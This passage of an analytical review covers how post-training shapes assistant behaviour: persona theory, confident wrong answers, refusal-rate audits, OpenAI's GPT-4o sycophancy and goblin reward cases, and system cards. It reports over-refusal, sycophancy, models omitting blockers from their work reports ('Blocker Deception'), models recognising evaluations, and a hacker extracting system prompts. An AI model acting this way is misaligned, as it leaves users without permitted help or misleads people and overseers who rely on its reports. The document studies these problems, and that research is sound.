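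The scores also depend on how the test is given. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked post-trained models the same questions in 250 different orders, with random sampling turned off. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a typical question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering generally increased the variation, and rewriting the questions to suit language models didn't reduce it. Averaging several questions into a trait score should cancel some of this noise, but the researchers found that reordering alone could shift trait scores substantially.

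Contreras, by contrast, found almost perfect stability from one run to the next (correlations of at least 0.965). The difference is that Contreras asked every item in a fresh conversation with the same wording each time, and a model gives repeatable answers when the procedure is fixed. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the statements.

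Only Han and colleagues compared base and post-trained models, so most of this research can't show what post-training did. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models how to describe a helpful assistant without making them behave like one. That would explain the results, but none of these studies tested it by changing the training.

### The Assistant as a character

If questionnaires mostly elicit a description of a typical assistant, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of where that description comes from and why the model behaves as it does. To continue a story, a base model has to predict what each person in it would say and do, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and robots from science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant",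 and the model writes what that character would say. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to several earlier writers.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts with an 80% probability that the Assistant is a careful expert and a 20% probability that it is a know-all. The expert would answer a certain kind of question without hedging half the time, and the know-all 90% of the time. The probability of the know-all rises to 31% after one unhedged example and to 83% after five. The model would then sound sure even on subjects the examples didn't cover, as a know-all would.

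The best evidence comes from training that changes behaviour it didn't target. Models trained to slip security flaws into code started expressing a wish to harm people. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user's message asked for insecure code, which makes sense if the request changes what the code implies about the character who writes it. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Evidence also comes from models' internals, where Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant.

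Much of this is explanation after the fact, though the bird names are harder to explain away. Plenty of insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so the theory could also have fit the result if the first model had stayed benign.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different problem. Its researchers fine-tuned models only on stories about human characters, and the assistants picked up arbitrary quirks from them, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. The pretraining data probably contained no character with these quirks, so post-training can evidently add traits as well as select them. The theory's word "refines" allows for added traits, but allowing for them makes the theory less predictive.

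Marks and colleagues make no explicit prediction about overconfidence, but the know-all example suggests that a confident tone might spread across subjects, perhaps with high stated percentages regardless of difficulty, which is roughly what post-trained Llama 3.1 produced. The theory explains much less about token probabilities and repeated sampling. In the A, B and C example, reward training makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, whatever character it is playing. And when Bereket and Leskovec removed one division from the GRPO algorithm, overconfidence largely disappeared, although the task and the reward were the same. It is hard to see how that division could have changed the evidence about the Assistant's character.

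The theory implies that the wording of a refusal matters. Marks and colleagues compare two ways of training a model to keep its system prompt private. Training it to deny knowing the contents should make it more likely to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't share them carries no such risk. But training a model to deny knowledge may not always teach it to lie. In their example, a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a liar, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character wouldn't be lying, even though the system as a whole withholds information.

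By the same logic, refusing to answer a question about shooting a photo suggests a character who is timid or doesn't listen, and giving a specific reason for refusing a harmful request suggests one who understands the request. Kim and Kim did find less over-refusal after training on specific reasons. But when they added a stock refusal to the examples containing "shoot", over-refusal hardly spread to other alarming words such as "kill", whereas a timid character's would have. A learned association with one word explains this better than timidity does, although the model also became less willing to answer questions about money.

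### When no character fits

The main objection to persona theory is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would behave that way. SFT, by contrast, trains the model on examples that some person or model wrote, so it is easy to imagine a character who would write them. The essay *how does reinforcement learning affect models* calls persona theory one of the most useful theories so far, but adds that such simple theories almost certainly won't be perfectly correct, and that reinforcement learning is one of the main methods developers are now scaling up. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future.

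Marks and colleagues largely accept the risk. They note that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text and so no characters to draw on. They expect much larger post-training runs to give more room for behaviour of this kind. But they argue that adapting an existing character is usually the simplest way for a network to fit the training. They add that they didn't notice the theory getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, though they describe this as an impression.

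They also report behaviour that a pure simulator of characters shouldn't show. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. In its continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning script 1% of the time. In similar tests, its base model gave the two sides of the coin about equal probability. The continuation was part of the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text attributed to the user. Post-trained models also have some internal features that their base models lack (under 1% in one study), often related to refusal and other assistant-specific behaviour.

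The Psych-201 findings are compatible with the theory because the two use "human-like" in different senses. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes human-like behaviour as the default for AI assistants, meaning that they express emotions and talk as people do. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models less human-like, meaning that the models become worse at predicting experimental participants. A character who is a patient expert would be worse than a base model at predicting a tired volunteer's mistakes, but would still be a human-like character.

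### Measurements and minds

Several terms in this research, including "human-like" and "overconfident", can refer either to a number or to something much broader, such as a psychological trait. When "overconfident" means only that confidence exceeds accuracy, it doesn't imply a mind. A weather program is overconfident in this sense if it rains on only 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 90% chance of rain.

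People also use "overconfident" to explain behaviour or to predict other behaviour. In a person, overconfidence is partly a matter of character, so we expect someone who overrates their answers to sound sure, describe themselves as sure and brush off objections. In language models, these behaviours don't go together. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and the other signals, and Contreras found little correlation between models' self-reported boldness and the boldness that people saw in them. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widened the lead of models' preferred answers over the alternatives, but also made models quicker to drop those answers when the user asked "Are you sure?". A model can therefore be called overconfident on a given measure and set of questions, but that is a poor basis for guessing how it will behave in an argument.

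Calling a model "cautious" is easier to defend than one might expect, if the word summarises what observers see. People and model judges agreed fairly well on which models were guarded. But caution depends on more than a model's weights. Llama 2 refused far fewer safe requests once Röttger and colleagues deleted its system prompt.

Some labels imply that a model has a mind. Han and colleagues call calibration "epistemic honesty", but dishonesty means knowing one thing and saying another. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time may have no better estimate anywhere in its network. Calling it dishonest would require evidence of a more accurate internal estimate that it fails to report. "Sycophancy" has the same problem if it means a wish to please, because Yao and colleagues found that mentioning an option without endorsing it also pulled models' answers towards it.

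Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers discuss the motives of characters in a novel. This avoids claiming that the network has a mind, but it still requires evidence, because a character's traits are useful only if they predict what the character does next. The failure of questionnaires doesn't settle whether the Assistant has such traits, since characters in novels misdescribe themselves too. A better test is whether a trait observed in one kind of behaviour also appears in another, and confidence often does not.

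## Behaviour of deployed models

The companies that make the most widely used assistants don't release their base models, intermediate checkpoints or training data. Outsiders can still send an assistant thousands of prompts and count how often it hedges, refuses or gives way to the user. They can also compare assistants from different companies on the same prompts, and repeat the test on later versions to see whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. But they can't find the cause of a behaviour this way, because that requires a copy of the same model from before the training in question, or one trained differently.

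Outside researchers may not know whether a deployed assistant's behaviour comes from the model's weights. The assistant combines a model with a system prompt and often separate safety filters, and the company can change any of these without announcing it.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied how five post-trained models word their mistakes. The models' weights are public, but the researchers used a cloud service that returned no token probabilities, so they could study only the text a user would see.

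They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with its main subject removed. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", to which a sensible response is to ask which chief. Before scoring any answers, they registered four hypotheses:

1. The error rate on incomplete specialist questions would be at least 15 percentage points higher than on complete general ones.
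2. Models would still sound sure when they were wrong.
3. Every model would get specialist questions wrong at least 10 points more often than general ones.
4. Models would treat users differently depending on who they said they were, for example by giving experts fewer safety warnings.

The second hypothesis had no numerical threshold, but the result was fairly clear, with 75.3% of wrong answers containing no hedge. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedges were somewhat informative. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the others. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A user who checked only the hedged answers would check about 17% of all answers and catch about a quarter of the mistakes.

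| Model | Asked for clarification or declined, incomplete questions | Wrong answers, complete questions | Wrong answers, incomplete questions | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

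The error rates in the table leave out questions that a model didn't try to answer.

The 75.3% somewhat overstates how sure the models sounded. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. That category held 73.2% of the wrong answers, and only 2.1% used emphatic words such as "definitely". This fits the earlier evidence from reward models, which penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. The system prompt may also have discouraged hedging, since it told the models to answer "accurately and concisely".

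When a question's subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the guess. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and incomplete versions of a question, it was right only on the complete version 97 times and right only on the incomplete version 20 times. Yet the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). Kalai and colleagues would expect such guessing from models whose developers want high scores under binary grading, but the experiment doesn't test why the models guessed.

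Despite its title, the study measures confident tone, not overconfidence. The researchers had planned to get a second signal of confidence by repeating questions and checking whether the answers agreed, but they didn't run that part.

The first and third hypotheses held by wide margins, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Over half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around misconceptions, which makes them difficult whether or not they are specialised. Another 14 questions referred to answer options the models never saw. Without those 14, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the subject was missing.

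The fourth hypothesis mostly failed. Models gave physicians and patients answers of similar length, though both got longer answers than users who said nothing about themselves. Claiming expertise didn't reduce safety warnings. Only the prediction about pronouns held. When models used "he" or "she" for a nurse, they used "she" 117 times out of 118.

Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and because they made the same mistake, their agreement looked excellent. The researchers later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, with help from an AI assistant, and published the list. Without this correction, the audit would have counted some of the models' most careful replies as confident errors.

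Gemma 4 made far fewer of its mistakes without hedging than Gemma 3 did. Outside tests are good at finding differences like this between versions. But the two models differ in size as well as training, and Sadi and colleagues tested no base models, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Refusal rates across model families

Al Hasan and Biswas ran a much larger test of refusals, collecting over 7.1 million replies. Besides OR-Bench and XSTest, they used ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe reply or an unsafe one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how often current assistants refuse.

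Over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.04% for Mistral 7B to 40.7% for Airavata. (The paper's text gives 0.26% as the minimum and counts 21 models, but its full table lists 22.) Most models were near the lower end, with half of them below 3% and only three above 10%. A selection shows how they differ:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Unsafe replies to toxic prompts, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, ToxiGen |
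|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.1% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 50.0% |

Cui and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The newer audit found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe replies, but that result depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation in the OR-Bench results is about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe replies, although with 21 models this could be chance. There is probably some tradeoff, but it can be avoided, since Qwen2.5 32B did very well on both measures.

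Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal habits are stable within a model family, which would suggest that the habits come from post-training rather than architecture or size. Their evidence is weak. Their statistical test of whether families differ in over-refusal fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). They describe a modest rise on ToxiGen from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but that description leaves out the 17.1% for Llama 3 in between. On OR-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless prompts than Qwen2.5 7B, though they treat Llama as the cautious family.

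Comparing the table's two assistants, from DeepSeek and Qwen, supports the paper's conclusion better, though the paper doesn't draw out this comparison. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter model on the Qwen2.5 32B base model, so the two assistants share their pretraining. Both almost never refused harmless prompts, but the DeepSeek model replied unsafely to 15.7% of toxic ones and the Qwen model to none. The two companies' post-training can explain that difference, while architecture and size can't, but the replies don't show which part of the post-training mattered.

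A second judge model gave almost the same over-refusal rates as the first, with a correlation of 0.99. For unsafe replies, the correlation was only 0.36, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen rose from 0.11% to 1.12% with the second judge. The study's human review of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which judge is better. The reviewer reportedly agreed with one judge 47 times and with the other 41 times, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in every case.

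An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. This looks like the reliance on surface cues that refusal training can produce.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers can investigate causes that outsiders can't, and OpenAI has twice published an account of doing so. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

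OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a model update to reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores responses with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a training signal can lead a model to flatter users even if the original signal is unchanged. Suppose the original signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the original signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If the original signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training reinforces it.

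OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward agreeable replies, such a trial will favour a model that has learned to be agreeable. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

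At the time, Fortune (2025) reported a different explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who obtained what appeared to be GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had restored the old weights and edited the prompt within about two days, so comparing the prompts couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. The prompt may have contributed, but according to OpenAI, training had also changed, which no outside test could have revealed.

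Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, which is good evidence that something in the update caused it. That account still doesn't prove that the thumbs-up data caused it, because the update combined several changes, including to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no comparison with a model trained on everything except the user ratings. In the checkpoint studies, much of the sycophancy had appeared by the end of SFT. This case adds that a change of reward can apparently make an assistant already in use noticeably more sycophantic.

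### Goblins

The other case is sillier and better documented. In late April 2026, people noticed an odd instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026), the instruction was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders could tell from this that OpenAI had a problem with its model mentioning creatures, but not what had caused it.

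OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT came to use the word "goblin" more often. Its use rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The rise became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the other settings.

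This alone wouldn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy setting's system prompt asked for playful language. So OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others the model wrote for the same task. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the tasks had differed, the reward might have been higher only because it was higher on tasks where creatures come up naturally.

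The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It also describes a loop that could carry the habit into later models. A response that mentions a goblin is rewarded, the model produces more like it, and some of those end up in the SFT data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many such responses. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

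OpenAI has direct evidence of the reward's role because it could read the scores. The claim that the habit spread to ordinary conversations rests on two rates rising together during training, which something else in the same run could have caused. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but its account includes no results from a model trained without them. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus for mentioning a goblin was.

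Even so, the case shows that comparing checkpoints can mislead researchers about where a behaviour came from. A researcher with GPT-5.5's checkpoints might have found that mentions of goblins became common during SFT and blamed SFT, when the habit would have come from a reward given to an earlier model whose responses were then reused. Yang and colleagues raised the same possibility for sycophancy, and the goblin habit is a plausible example that a developer found in its own data.

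An outsider also seems unlikely to have guessed the cause. Nobody would test for goblins before noticing them, and someone who had noticed them would probably have suspected fantasy novels in the pretraining data.

### What developers publish about current models

Developers also publish test results with each major model, usually in a document called a system card. These results cover models that outsiders can't otherwise examine, but they provide limited information about over-refusal, factual errors and calibration.

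OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents its over-refusal result as a chart comparing the model with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the other two and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI adds that the model is less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach excessive or judgmental caveats. This is further evidence that a model can be safe without over-refusing.

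The main safety tests in the card use difficult conversations based on real ones, which OpenAI selected because its existing models were handling them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. This selection can also make a new model look better than older ones when it isn't. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%. The effect also favours the new model in the published comparison, but it is probably much smaller there because OpenAI built the test around several models.

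OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for factual errors on cases that users had flagged. This can show whether known mistakes persist, but users flag only the errors they notice. They can easily miss a confident mistake about an obscure subject, and such mistakes may matter most for overconfidence.

The card hardly mentions calibration, and its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no section on it, a pattern Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found in nine earlier model families. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty and takes it to mean expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. That is closer to hedging and abstention than to calibration as researchers measure it. A model could get better at this while still stating percentages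 that are far too high. The same summary reports that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, but this again compares models from only one company.

Results like these can't be compared across developers. OpenAI's difficult conversations come from its own users, and no other company's model has been tested on them. OpenAI notes that even scores from two of its own cards are generally not comparable, because it changes the prompts, graders and policies between releases. The safest comparison is between models in the same table of the same card.

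Public benchmarks may get round this, but only if developers run them in the same way. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave each score as the highest achieved at any effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. A competitor with an equally good model could look worse if it reported scores from a single setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

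Comparisons between developers have to rely on outside studies that give every model the same prompts and score the replies in the same way. The hedging rates from Sadi and colleagues meet this standard, as do the over-refusal rates from Al Hasan and Biswas, on which two judges agreed. Al Hasan and Biswas's rates of unsafe replies are less reliable because they vary so much with the choice of judge. None of these figures covers the leading closed models.

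Deployed models are also getting harder to test from outside. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A researcher who sends thousands of alarming prompts from one account might be flagged, and would then measure more refusals than an ordinary user sees.

OpenAI's latest models also improved in some respects and got worse in others. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

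To a user, such a report is much like a wrong answer without a hedge, because nothing in the wording suggests a need to check it. It differs from overconfidence because the model ran into the obstacle during the task and didn't mention it. This omission is easier to test for, since one can compare the report with the record of the work. It doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone, even if the heading suggests it did.

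These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI also found that extra system-prompt instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so people who use the models without them may get more reports that leave out what went wrong.
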